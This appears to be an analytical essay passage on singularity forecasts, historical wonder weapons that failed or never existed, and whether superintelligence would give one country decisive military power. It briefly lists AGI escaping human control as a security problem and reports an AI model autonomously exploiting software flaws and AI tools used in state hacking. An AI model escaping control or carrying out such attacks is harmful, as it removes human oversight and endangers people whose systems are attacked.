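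In late 2026, Axios reported that the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, a figure revised upward partly because of investment in AI. That is fast for a rich country, but building a data centre adds to output whether or not its AI makes anyone more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that businesses outside farming produced only 2.1% more per hour than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity growth was not accelerating, so the test most directly relevant to a singularity was still not met.

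The income test has moved the other way. The International Business Times reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the same quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Owners of capital receive only part of the rest, which also includes some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth doesn't take off until capital's share reaches about 80%.

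These tests are good at detecting the slow transformation in Nordhaus's model, but they could easily miss a sudden one. Suppose an industry makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. It adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth in the first year, but after ten years it is as large as everything else was at the start. Hanson notes that such fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them, so this would be rare. Still, an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies might be well under way before it appeared in national productivity figures.

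### The record of dated forecasts

For more than sixty years, people have been predicting when the singularity, or the machines that would cause it, will arrive. These predictions are hard to score because, as Sanders observes, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold. The table uses each forecaster's own wording where possible.

| Forecast | Year made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
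| Von Foerster and colleagues: infinite population on 13 November 2026 | 1960 | Failed |
| Good: explosive progress through machine intelligence in 1978 | 1962 | Failed |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | 1965 | Failed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years | 1993 | Failed, on the usual reading |
| Vinge: the same event between 2005 and 2030 | 1993 | Open |
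| Kurzweil: detailed understanding of every brain region within two decades | 2005 | Failed |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | 1999 | Open, partly met |
| Kurzweil: the Singularity in 2045 | 2005 | Open |

Good offered 1978 as a guess, and in 1965 he gave his forecast only better-than-even odds. A single miss at those odds is little evidence about his judgement, but it does show that a convincing account of how an intelligence explosion would work doesn't help predict when one would happen.

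Vinge gave exact years because a critic had told him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. As of December 2026, his window has four years left, and no AI system is better than people in every area. But Vinge also allowed for people who work so closely with computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent. A mathematician who proves the Riemann hypothesis with an AI model comes close to that description. People who agree on all the facts may therefore still disagree at the end of 2030 about whether his forecast came true.

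Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has a narrow version and a broad one. In the narrow version, which he gave in 2005, computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, by the end of the 2020s. Language models have already done this in short text conversations. A bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires much longer interviews, and nobody has settled it. In the broad version, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes, AI will by 2029 "do everything that any human being can do". That forecast remains open, and physical work is probably the hardest part. Many researchers found the date eccentric when Kurzweil chose it in 1999, but some forecasters who study the speed of AI research now expect machines to overtake experts even sooner.

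Kurzweil deserves credit for that, though his accuracy varies. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a review of his 2005 book, finds him good at predicting the direction of technology but less accurate over long periods and worse at judging how society will respond. His prediction that nanotechnology-based factories would make almost any product from cheap raw materials in the 2020s is nowhere near coming true.

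Kurzweil still stands by his dates of 2029 and 2045, according to a Hungarian report from September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). The increase in intelligence he predicts for 2045 has varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying that merging with AI will multiply human intelligence a billionfold, while the Hungarian report gives a millionfold. Either way, the merger would need a brain-computer connection far beyond anything that exists. Today's most advanced implants let a few paralysed people control a computer by recording from about a thousand points in a brain of some 86 billion neurons.

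## Wonder weapons that failed, or never existed

Long before anyone applied the idea to computers, people promised that a single invention would change everything, and many of those promises concerned war. A wonder weapon is one that people expect to decide a conflict by itself. The phrase translates *Wunderwaffe*, a word Nazi propagandists made famous during the Second World War. Some wonder weapons worked but changed little. Others failed when physicists tested them, or were never properly tested. A few existed only in books, newspaper stories and swindlers' sales pitches.

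### Real weapons that did not decide the war

By 1943, Germany was losing ground in the Soviet Union and Allied bombers were destroying its cities. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, began promising miracle weapons that would reverse the course of the war and avenge the bombing. Germany used two of them on a large scale in 1944. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a bomb inside, an early cruise missile. The V-2 was the first ballistic missile used in combat, and it arrived faster than sound, so nobody could hear it coming or shoot it down. The "V" stood for *Vergeltung*, or vengeance.

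Michael Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943* describes a meeting in July 1943 at which the V-2's developers showed Hitler a film of a successful launch. He declared the rocket the weapon that could decide the war. Army weapons experts had won support for it in the 1930s partly by warning that Germany might fall behind in a missile race, although they had only sketchy information about foreign rockets. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German V-Weapons* quotes Goebbels's remark that the rocket weighed 14 tons and that the English public would probably panic. Most of that weight was fuel, and the warhead weighed about one ton.

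The first V-1s hit London in June 1944, and Goebbels soon announced that life there had practically come to a standstill. Adam Lynch reports that more than a million people had left by early September, but the city kept working. Churchill was worried enough to propose dropping poison gas on German cities. The crisis passed in August, when reorganised anti-aircraft defences shot down many more of the missiles and Allied troops overran the launch sites in France. The V-2 attacks began in September, but Goebbels waited two months to announce them because his exaggerations about the V-1 had left Germans disillusioned.

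In a later essay, *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"* (2020), Neufeld estimates that Germany launched about 22,000 V-1s and 3,000 V-2s. Each V-2 cost at least ten times as much as a V-1, so the V-2s cost more in total than the V-1s. Neither weapon could reliably hit anything smaller than a large city. The V-2 warheads weighed about 3,000 tons in total, whereas British bombers dropped more than 4,800 tons of bombs on Dortmund in a single raid in March 1945.

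Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, cites an American estimate that V-weapon production in 1944 and 1945 cost as much as 24,000 fighters, at a time when Germany built 36,000 aircraft a year. Germany lacked the fuel and trained pilots to use that many more fighters, but the estimate shows how much it spent on weapons that failed to change the course of the war.

*The V-Weapons Offensive*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal, argues that the V-weapons nevertheless had significant strategic influence. The argument has some merit, because the Allies sent heavy bombers against launch sites in France months before the first missile landed. Fear of the weapons therefore diverted Allied resources even before the weapons worked. The V-2 diverted fewer resources than the V-1 because there was no effective defence against it.

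Germany's V-2 rocket was not ready for production until 1944 because it was so hard to develop. After the war, German generals wrote memoirs that blamed Hitler for holding up new weapons, which encouraged a popular story that the V-weapons came just too late to save Germany. Neufeld's archival research shows that Hitler's doubts delayed the V-2 by only a few months, and mainly slowed work on a factory that the army had ordered before the rocket had ever flown. Neufeld concludes that the new weapons came too early, before engineers had reliable jet engines or accurate guidance. In his view, the atomic bomb was the only true superweapon of the war.

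### Claims that failed a test or never faced one

After the First World War, many people in Britain feared that unstoppable bombers could destroy cities. In 1924 the inventor Harry Grindell Matthews claimed to have an invisible ray that could stop aircraft engines, explode gunpowder and kill at a distance. He gave its maximum range as five to eight miles but would not explain how it worked. The motoring magazine Autocar accepted his refusal, reasoning that nobody could expect him to disclose a device whose value lay in war. His short film, quoted by HistoryNet, suggested that the ray might destroy a city. In Parliament, an MP urged the government to test the ray before a foreign power bought it (Hansard, 1924).

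The Air Ministry tried to test Grindell Matthews's ray. Its account, which the Otago Daily Times printed in *The “Death Ray”* (1924), describes a demonstration on 26 May at which he lit a lamp and stopped a small motorcycle engine about 15 yards away, using his own equipment in his own laboratory. The ministry then offered him £1,000 if he could stop an engine that it supplied. He would not have to reveal anything about the ray, only to give the government 14 days to consider further negotiations. He refused and left the country, explaining that he had already given the demonstrations he had promised and that he would lose a French offer if he waited. That might excuse one refusal, but he never passed an independent test in the remaining 17 years of his life.

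The minister William Leach told MPs that the government's own staff could reproduce everything Grindell Matthews had shown. Hansard also records an MP asking him not to spend public money on "any blackmailing individual" who threatened to sell an invention abroad.

Range was the main physical problem. A ray that spreads out like light from a lamp weakens with the square of the distance. Producing the same effect at five miles as at 15 yards would take about 340,000 times as much power, because the distance is nearly 590 times as great. A narrow beam would lose less, but nobody in 1924 knew how to make one powerful enough.

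Airminded's *The death ray men*, an article on a historian's blog, lists 25 other people who claimed to have a death ray before 1939. It also considers the best excuse for Grindell Matthews, that the Wright brothers were just as suspicious when they tried to sell their aeroplane. But other engineers soon built aeroplanes, and nobody ever produced a practical death ray. In 1935, Harry Wimperis, an Air Ministry official who had watched the 1924 demonstration, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether such a ray was possible. Watson-Watt answered that it was not, but that radio waves could detect aircraft, and this led to British radar.

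In 1934, Nikola Tesla, the engineer famous for his work on alternating current, announced a weapon he called "teleforce" and said it could bring down 10,000 aircraft from 250 miles away. It would use enormous voltages to fire a narrow stream of tiny metal particles, which he chose over rays because rays spread out. He argued that any country with the weapon would be safe from attack, so war would become pointless. Newspapers took him seriously because his earlier inventions were real.

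Air would have been a serious obstacle, because a tungsten grain a hundredth of a millimetre across would hit its own mass of air within about ten centimetres and slow drastically. Tesla offered the weapon to several governments but never demonstrated it. After his death in 1943, John G. Trump, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined his papers for the US government. He judged them largely speculative and found no new principle that would work.

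#### The X-ray laser

The Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", revived the hope of a perfect defence, this time against nuclear missiles. President Reagan called for such a defence in March 1983. Physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory were already working on one possible component, an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The bomb, surrounded by thin rods, would explode in space. In the instant before the explosion destroyed them, the rods would absorb its energy and fire narrow beams of X-rays at enemy missiles.

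Its chief promoters were Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, and his Livermore colleague Lowell Wood. Their claims are unusually well documented because the General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, investigated them. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) quotes a letter that Teller sent in December 1984 to Paul Nitze, the chief American arms-control negotiator. Teller wrote that one laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile within its view. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 such missiles. Livermore had not yet run any nuclear tests of this version, which existed mainly as calculations.

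Roy Woodruff, who ran the programme at Livermore, wrote a letter to correct this impression. He thought such a weapon was "not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, so Woodruff briefed Nitze in person. In 1986 Batzel told a congressional committee that no data supported the desk-sized weapon. He later added that no data refuted it either, but this was a weak defence because nobody had fully tested the design.

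Blaming Teller alone would be too simple. GAO found that the laboratory's official statements, including some by Woodruff, were similar to most of the claims Woodruff objected to. Scientists who knew the programme disagreed about whether those claims were accurate, and GAO did not try to settle the question. Wood's 1985 briefing to the head of the CIA relied on test results that Livermore believed at the time but later found to be wrong. Officials who heard Teller and Wood told a government investigator that they did not feel misled.

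According to GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), the US government allocated $4.9 billion to lasers and particle beams for missile defence between 1985 and 1993. The nuclear concepts were only part of this, and the technologies overall progressed more slowly than expected. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and nobody has built an X-ray laser weapon.

#### The hafnium bomb

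The hafnium bomb depended on a nuclear isomer, an atomic nucleus that stays in a high-energy state for an unusually long time. The hafnium isomer has a half-life of 31 years. Each nucleus stores 2.45 million electronvolts, so a gram holds about as much energy as 300 kilograms of TNT. Releasing that energy all at once might make a new kind of bomb.

Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported in 1999 that X-rays could trigger the release. His team used a dental X-ray machine and less than a millionth of a gram of the isomer. Gamma rays from the sample rose by a few percent at two energies, less than three standard deviations above the background. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) reports that three published replies soon pointed out that the effect would require the nuclei to absorb X-rays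 about a million times more readily than theory allowed.

Physicists from three national laboratories then repeated the experiment at Argonne, near Chicago, with X-rays more than 100,000 times as intense. According to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001), they had expected an enormous signal if Collins was right.

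| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Collins's group with a dental X-ray machine, reported in 1999 | Increase of a few percent, under three standard deviations |
| Argonne, reported in 2001 | No effect |
| Collins's group at a Japanese X-ray facility, reported in 2002 | Increase of four standard deviations at one X-ray energy |
| Argonne, repeated in 2002 | No effect |
| James Carroll, a former member of Collins's group | No effect in several experiments |

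Collins first replied to Argonne, reasonably, that aluminium in the sample had blocked the low-energy X-rays that did the triggering. The Argonne team then put thin layers of hafnium on beryllium, which lets such X-rays through, and still found no triggering. The laboratory concluded that any remaining effect was at least ten thousand times smaller than the published claims. Collins then objected that the new sample contained too little of the isomer.

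Even his own figures gave no reason to expect a useful weapon. He had suggested that about one in 600 of the relevant X-ray absorptions triggered a nucleus. From this, William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, calculated that it would take 16 million electronvolts of X-rays to release 2.45 million. A bomb would need a chain reaction, with each decay triggering others, and Herrmannsfeldt calculated that this was impossible.

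Officials took the claim seriously for reasons other than the data. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, Peter Zimmerman recalls his briefing from the Defense Intelligence Agency just before he became a government arms-control adviser. Russia had shown interest in isomers and had a large, expensive "enigma site" whose purpose was unknown, so his briefers concluded it was probably an isomer laboratory. They also told him about a five-pound hafnium grenade with the force of 2,000 tons of TNT. Five pounds of the pure isomer contain only about a third of that energy, and no soldier could have thrown the grenade far enough to survive. According to *Superbomb* (2006), Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was nevertheless said to want a hafnium bomb within 18 months.

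Zimmerman commissioned a review by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which rejected the claim. But the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up a panel to plan large-scale production before anyone had confirmed that triggering worked. The panel invited Collins to speak but refused to invite the Argonne team, because that would be "too disruptive". DARPA cut the $30 million budget roughly in half in 2004, and Congress soon barred the Defense Department from spending money on isomers. The Energy Department backed a further experiment, whose results had not appeared when Zimmerman wrote his account. The experimenters had rejected all the controls he suggested to keep them from favouring the result they wanted. Zimmerman was a determined opponent of the project, but the published experiments support his view of the physics.

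### Legends

The "Nazi Bell", or *Die Glocke*, first appeared in print 55 years after World War II ended. In *Nazi Wonder Weapons and Their Impact on Ufology*, Jason Colavito traces it to *Prawda o Wunderwaffe*, a 2000 book by the Polish writer Igor Witkowski. Witkowski described a metal bell about 15 feet high and 9 feet wide that SS scientists had supposedly tested at a mine near today's Czech border. He wrote that it harmed plants and animals and may have been an anti-gravity engine.

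Witkowski's evidence was the transcript of an interrogation of an SS officer, Jakob Sporrenberg. He said Polish intelligence had let him read and transcribe it but not copy it. Nobody else has produced it. According to Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, the Allies found no trace of such a device in the German records they captured. The mine was a site for making conventional explosives, and a ring of concrete pillars that believers call a launch site appears to be the base of a cooling tower.

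The story grew as others retold it. Nick Cook, a British aviation writer, brought it to English readers and quoted an anonymous physicist who claimed that the Bell was a time machine. Joseph Farrell, an American author, then identified the Bell with an alleged UFO crash in Pennsylvania. The television series *Ancient Aliens* brought that version to millions of viewers. These accounts added details but no documents. Colavito thinks the real achievements of German rocketry helped make such stories believable, because the United States reinforced the engineers' reputation by recruiting them after the war. The legend has survived because there is no device to test.

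Red mercury has harmed more people. According to *The Curious Case of Red Mercury* (Camp, 2013), Soviet newspapers began publishing articles about a mysterious substance with this name in the late 1980s. Believers said it could guide missiles, hide aircraft from radar or set off a hydrogen bomb without uranium or plutonium. The Soviet collapse made it plausible that someone was selling nuclear secrets. Dealers asked $100,000 to $300,000 for a kilogram of red mercury.

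*Red Mercury* (Hounam, 1992), a newspaper article by a believer, shows how the story reached Western readers. It described a compound of mercury and antimony oxides that had fetched up to £1 million a pint, and warned that Iraq and Libya would go to almost any lengths to get it. Some experts believed the story too. Samuel Cohen, the physicist known as the father of the neutron bomb, insisted that red mercury was real and that Russia had sold it abroad.

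The samples that police seized contained ordinary mercury compounds, or mercury mixed with red dye. *In Which the Islamic State Falls for the Red Mercury Scam* (benedante, 2015) quotes a US Department of Energy newsletter that described the trade as a "half-baked scam". Camp reports a common belief that Soviet intelligence planted the first articles to find out who wanted a cheap bomb. That would explain the vague descriptions, but he cites no Soviet document as evidence. In southern Africa, people died trying to extract red mercury from landmines after hearing a rumour that the mines contained it. Arms dealers may have started the rumour to sell old stock. The Islamic State was still trying to buy the substance in the 2010s.

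### What the claims have in common

Secrecy often took the place of evidence in these stories, and several depended on a single inventor, laboratory or book. Supporters tended to present the weapon as a way out of a desperate position, and to warn that an enemy might already have it or soon get it.

| Claim | Secrecy in place of evidence | One source | Rescue from a desperate position | Fear of a rival |
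|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-weapons | No, the weapons existed | No | Yes, from defeat | Yes, in the 1930s |
| Grindell Matthews's ray | Yes | Yes | Yes, from bombers | Yes, France |
| Tesla's teleforce | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not clearly |
| X-ray laser | Partly | Mainly one laboratory | Yes, from nuclear missiles | Yes, the Soviet Union |
| Hafnium bomb | Only in its last stage | One research group | No | Yes, Russia |
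| Nazi Bell | Yes | Yes | Not clearly | Believers say America took it over |
| Red mercury | Yes | Unclear | Yes, for buyers who could not build a bomb | Yes, Iraq and Libya |

A government with a real new weapon has reason to hide it, but secrecy also gives promoters an excuse for showing no evidence. Collins published his first hafnium result in a leading physics journal, so critics could check his theory within weeks and repeat his experiment within about two years. Outsiders could not check the X-ray laser claims this way, and even GAO had to remove technical details from its public report. Even with published results, the hafnium project did not end quickly, because officials kept funding it after the experiments had failed.

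Repetition can hide how little evidence a claim has. Someone who reads the three books about the Bell by Witkowski, Cook and Farrell learns of only one alleged transcript. For the same reason, a second experiment by Collins's group was weaker evidence than one by physicists with no stake in the result.

A government that expects to lose a war may prefer a small chance of a decisive weapon to a larger number of ordinary ones. But desperation also makes it less likely to ask whether that chance is real. The hafnium project is an exception, because the United States did not expect to lose a war in 1999.

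Fear of a rival is harder to dismiss. Zimmerman did not want to repeat the mistake of Stanford Hooper, an American admiral whom physicists remember for turning away Enrico Fermi in 1939, when Fermi tried to interest the navy in nuclear explosives. Zimmerman also quotes British intelligence officers who used fear of rivals to argue for experiments with carrier pigeons after the Second World War: "If we do not experiment, other powers will." If a claim has one chance in a thousand of being true and ignoring it would mean losing a war, it deserves some attention, but not necessarily a production programme. The Air Ministry's offer in 1924 was a much better response, since it would have settled the matter for £1,000. A rival's interest is also poor evidence that a weapon works, because the rival may only be reacting to the same rumours.

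None of these features proves a claim false. The atomic bomb project was also secret, and its founders feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

### Franklin's thesis and its critics

In *War Stars*, the cultural historian H. Bruce Franklin traces Americans' hope in superweapons to a long-standing cultural faith in an ultimate defensive weapon that would end all war and bring American ideals to the whole world. In his view, the search for this weapon has instead produced an age of terror and endless war.

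*There Will Be War!* (Gray, 1994) recounts earlier hopes that new weapons would end war. Robert Fulton, the steamboat pioneer, also designed submarines and naval mines, and claimed that his inventions would make war obsolete. A century later, Thomas Edison predicted that machines would replace soldiers in battle, and in 1922 he argued that constant invention would make war unthinkable. Franklin traces the same hope through the strategic bomber and the atomic bomb to Star Wars. He thinks a weapon gets funded only if someone first imagines it and many more people then imagine a desirable future it would bring, which is why he gives so much attention to novels and films.

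In at least one clear case, fiction influenced a weapon. The physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war, in 1932, and soon afterwards began working out how a nuclear chain reaction could work. He later wrote that the discovery of fission suddenly made Wells's predictions seem real.

Kirkus Reviews (1988) objected that Franklin used so much fiction that he sometimes stretched the point. He discussed more than 200 novels and films and found significance even in a video game whose aim was to destroy Tokyo. The reviewer thought real people, from Fulton to the air-power campaigner Billy Mitchell, would have been enough to make the case. The criticism is fair, because anyone with thousands of stories to choose from can find a tradition in them, much as Kurzweil's critics say he found a trend in his milestones. Gray also observes that by the 1980s most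 pro-war science fiction writers had dropped the idea of peace through superweapons and treated war as natural and permanent. If so, Reagan took up that hope as these writers were abandoning it.

Franklin's explanation best fits Tesla's death ray and the X-ray laser, since their promoters offered Americans safety from attack. It explains the other cases less well, because Grindell Matthews found eager believers in Britain, Goebbels promised Germans revenge, and buyers of red mercury wanted a bomb of their own.

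## Whether superintelligence would be a decisive weapon

In 2025 the phrase "wonder weapon" returned to official debate in Washington, and this time the weapon was software. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation that often advises the American military, published a paper in February on the security problems AGI might bring. Mitre repeated its argument to a Senate subcommittee in March, in testimony also titled *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The problems were:

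- AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive wonder weapon.
- It might shift the balance of power more broadly, as armed forces adopt it on a large scale.
- It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- It might become an independent actor outside human control.
- The race to build it might make the world less stable.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon was a "splendid first cyber strike". Nuclear strategists call a surprise attack "splendid" if it destroys so much of an enemy's arsenal that the enemy cannot hit back. In the cyber version, AGI would exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences so well that the enemy could not respond with its own cyberattack. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. Such a model could search many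 systems at once for flaws and exploit them before defenders fixed them.

Even a perfect strike of this kind would not give the attacker a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. The victim would lose its ability to hack but might keep its soldiers and missiles. To be decisive, the strike would also have to disable those, keep them disabled until the attacker could take advantage, and lead to a victory that brought political control. Mitre himself cautioned the senators, citing the political scientist Michael Horowitz, that the ability to adopt a new technology has mattered more in military history than making the breakthrough first.

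### The case for complete dominance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much stronger claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. He expected this advantage to come from billions of automated scientists and engineers fitting a century of military progress into less than a decade, rather than from a single invention. It would be as if an army had gone from horses and trenches to stealth aircraft in a few years.

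Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and other technology.

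If a century of progress takes ten years, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years at the old pace. A lead of six months equals only five years, far less than the service life of a tank or a fighter aircraft. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might still be decisive, but his argument requires a rapid intelligence explosion, in which those months separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable. The estimates of returns to research are compatible with such an explosion but do not show that one will happen.

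The Gulf War also shows that a crushing victory can settle little. The coalition set out only to free Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein governed Iraq for another twelve years. When the United States removed him in 2003, it again beat the regular army quickly, but then spent years fighting an insurgency. Iraq had no nuclear weapons in either war.

### Opponents who adapt

Weisiger (2025), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI would bring real military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate. He points out that enemies learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an army can advance along either of two roads, and the defenders can block only one. If the attacking general tosses a coin in private, the defenders will choose the wrong road half the time, however intelligent they are. They can do better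 only once the attackers start to move.

But this limit depends on forces being scarce. Defenders with enough machines to block both roads do not need to guess which one to block. Weisiger's argument is therefore strong when applied to a brilliant planner commanding an ordinary army, but much weaker when applied to Aschenbrenner's full scenario, in which robot factories multiply and build billions of drones.

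Supplies raise the same issue. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming equipment and simple netting. Weisiger thinks modern firepower would destroy any military system so quickly that even an army run by AGI could fight only as fast as factories replaced its losses. Automated factories would replace them faster, but Aschenbrenner's own figures suggest that building up this capacity would take time. He thinks economies with superintelligence might grow by tens of percent a year. If two countries start out equal and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 3%, the first economy is only 1.6 times as large after two years, and about ten times as large after ten. The leader could put more of its output into weapons, but overwhelming industrial superiority still seems likely to take closer to a decade than the "couple years" Aschenbrenner mentions.

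Even good decisions carry risk. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they might have surrounded the German army. Weisiger argues that AGI might pick the best available gamble but could not remove the risk. An early military AGI might also have blind spots that enemies would learn to exploit, since today's models still make basic errors alongside their successes.

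Weapons planners have often assumed that a rival would be unable to counter a new weapon. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026), part of a roundtable in the *Texas National Security Review*, Herbert Lin calls this the "fallacy of the last move". In the early 1970s, the United States began fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. American policymakers assumed that nobody would match the technology for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did, using larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Both countries ended up less secure, because each could now destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave an advantage to whichever side fired first.

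Lin finds similar optimism about more recent weapons. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun, then cancelled it in 2021 because the barrels wore out and ships lacked the power to fire it quickly. Russia has used hypersonic missiles in Ukraine, where defenders shot many of them down. Lin blames this optimism on both institutions and psychology. Managers who compete for money have reason to sound hopeful, and people tend to hold unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence.

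Lin mostly chose weapons that disappointed, so these cases do not show how often bold promises fail. He also describes the opposite mistake of undervaluing a useful technology. In 1977 government auditors criticised the plan for what became GPS because its future users had not formally established a need for it, and American forces now worry about depending on it too much. Lin thinks AI may differ from guns and missiles because it organises other technologies, as the assembly line did, so people should judge it case by case. AI has made missile-warning satellites more sensitive, but an experimental program for recognising missiles in images was right only about 25% of the time when the viewing angle changed, and it gave its wrong answers 90% confidence.

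The fallacy of the last move, assuming that a rival won't answer a new weapon, is a mistake only if the rival has time to answer. The Soviet Union needed about five years to deploy multiple-warhead missiles after the United States did. A country whose research ran ten times faster than its rival's would make fifty years of progress, at the rival's pace, in those five years. Past arms races are therefore a much better guide to AGI that both sides have than to a superintelligence that only one side has.

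Weisiger's last objection is political. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than military weakness, and he expects AGI propaganda to make people in an occupied country more suspicious and more nationalist. His objection is convincing if human soldiers carry out the occupation. But insurgents often win by exhausting the occupier, and a robot force would have no families at home demanding its return. Aschenbrenner describes machines that could police and watch an entire population on a ruler's behalf. If such machines worked, an occupier would need much less cooperation from the people it governed.

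### Nuclear retaliation

A country that can destroy a rival's cities does not have to match its drones. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, bases his argument on this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. Nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army, so a weak state can deter a strong one. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it far too dangerous to invade.

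Fearon compares great-power wars before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. AGI could make a country much richer and better armed without changing this.

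To escape the auction, the country would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear forces in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make such an attack possible, because better sensors could find even hidden submarines and mobile launchers. He also expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon replies that nobody could rehearse the attack, and that thousands of steps would have to go right.

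The required standard is extremely high. Suppose the enemy has 300 warheads, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost certain |
| 99% | 3 | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 3% |

At 99.9%, the attacker would still run about a one-in-four risk of leaving at least one warhead, which might destroy a city. In reality the chances would not be independent, because one breakthrough against the enemy's communications could disable hundreds of warheads at once, and one unnoticed flaw in the plan could spare hundreds. The attacker would have no real data to show which to expect. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the odds reliably, because its simulations would rest on assumptions that only a nuclear war could test.

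Fearon means this argument to cover superintelligence as well as AGI. He writes that if people may credit a machine with any power they can imagine, the discussion turns into Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He therefore sets some limits. No machine could break the laws of physics, predict a private coin toss or say exactly how a complicated crisis will end. It would also need people and factories to turn its ideas into working military forces, and organisations resist change. Fearon admits that he has no answer to a machine that could brainwash a country's leaders, but such a machine would raise bigger worries than nuclear strategy.

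His case is more open to doubt on timing, because it assumes that threatened countries will improve their forces before a rival can exploit a weakness. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve new American missile submarines had begun its first deployment, the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. It would already be fifty years past the level once expected by the time that submarine retired.

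Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast. Even with faster research on sensors, a country would still have to install them across an ocean, and its rivals might be able to arrange decoys or new hiding places sooner. If the lead were only a few years, Fearon's argument seems stronger than Aschenbrenner's. If only one country had automated industry for a decade, nobody could say with much confidence whether its rivals' weapons would still deter it.

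Nuclear deterrence also protects only some countries, and only their most important interests. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage over most of the world but not over China or the United States. Fearon accepts that early users of AGI could win less important territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. He thinks better aim would generally favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. But he thinks a country that could secure its own military networks and disable its enemy's might have a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a short time.

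### What the 2026 cyber findings change

Weisiger, too, considered cyberspace the most plausible place for AGI to outperform people by a wide margin. He was reassured that Russia's cyberattacks had not brought Ukrainian society to a halt, even though Russia had every reason to use all its cyber weapons. He wrote in November 2025, five months before the evidence changed. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model independently found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, the British government's AI Security Institute called the model a step change and found it was the first to complete a 32-step test attack.

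The improvement had come quickly. According to Just Security, Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations in 2025 and got into only a handful. Mitre's scenario begins with a machine that finds flaws much faster than people can, and that part now looks far less speculative than when he testified.

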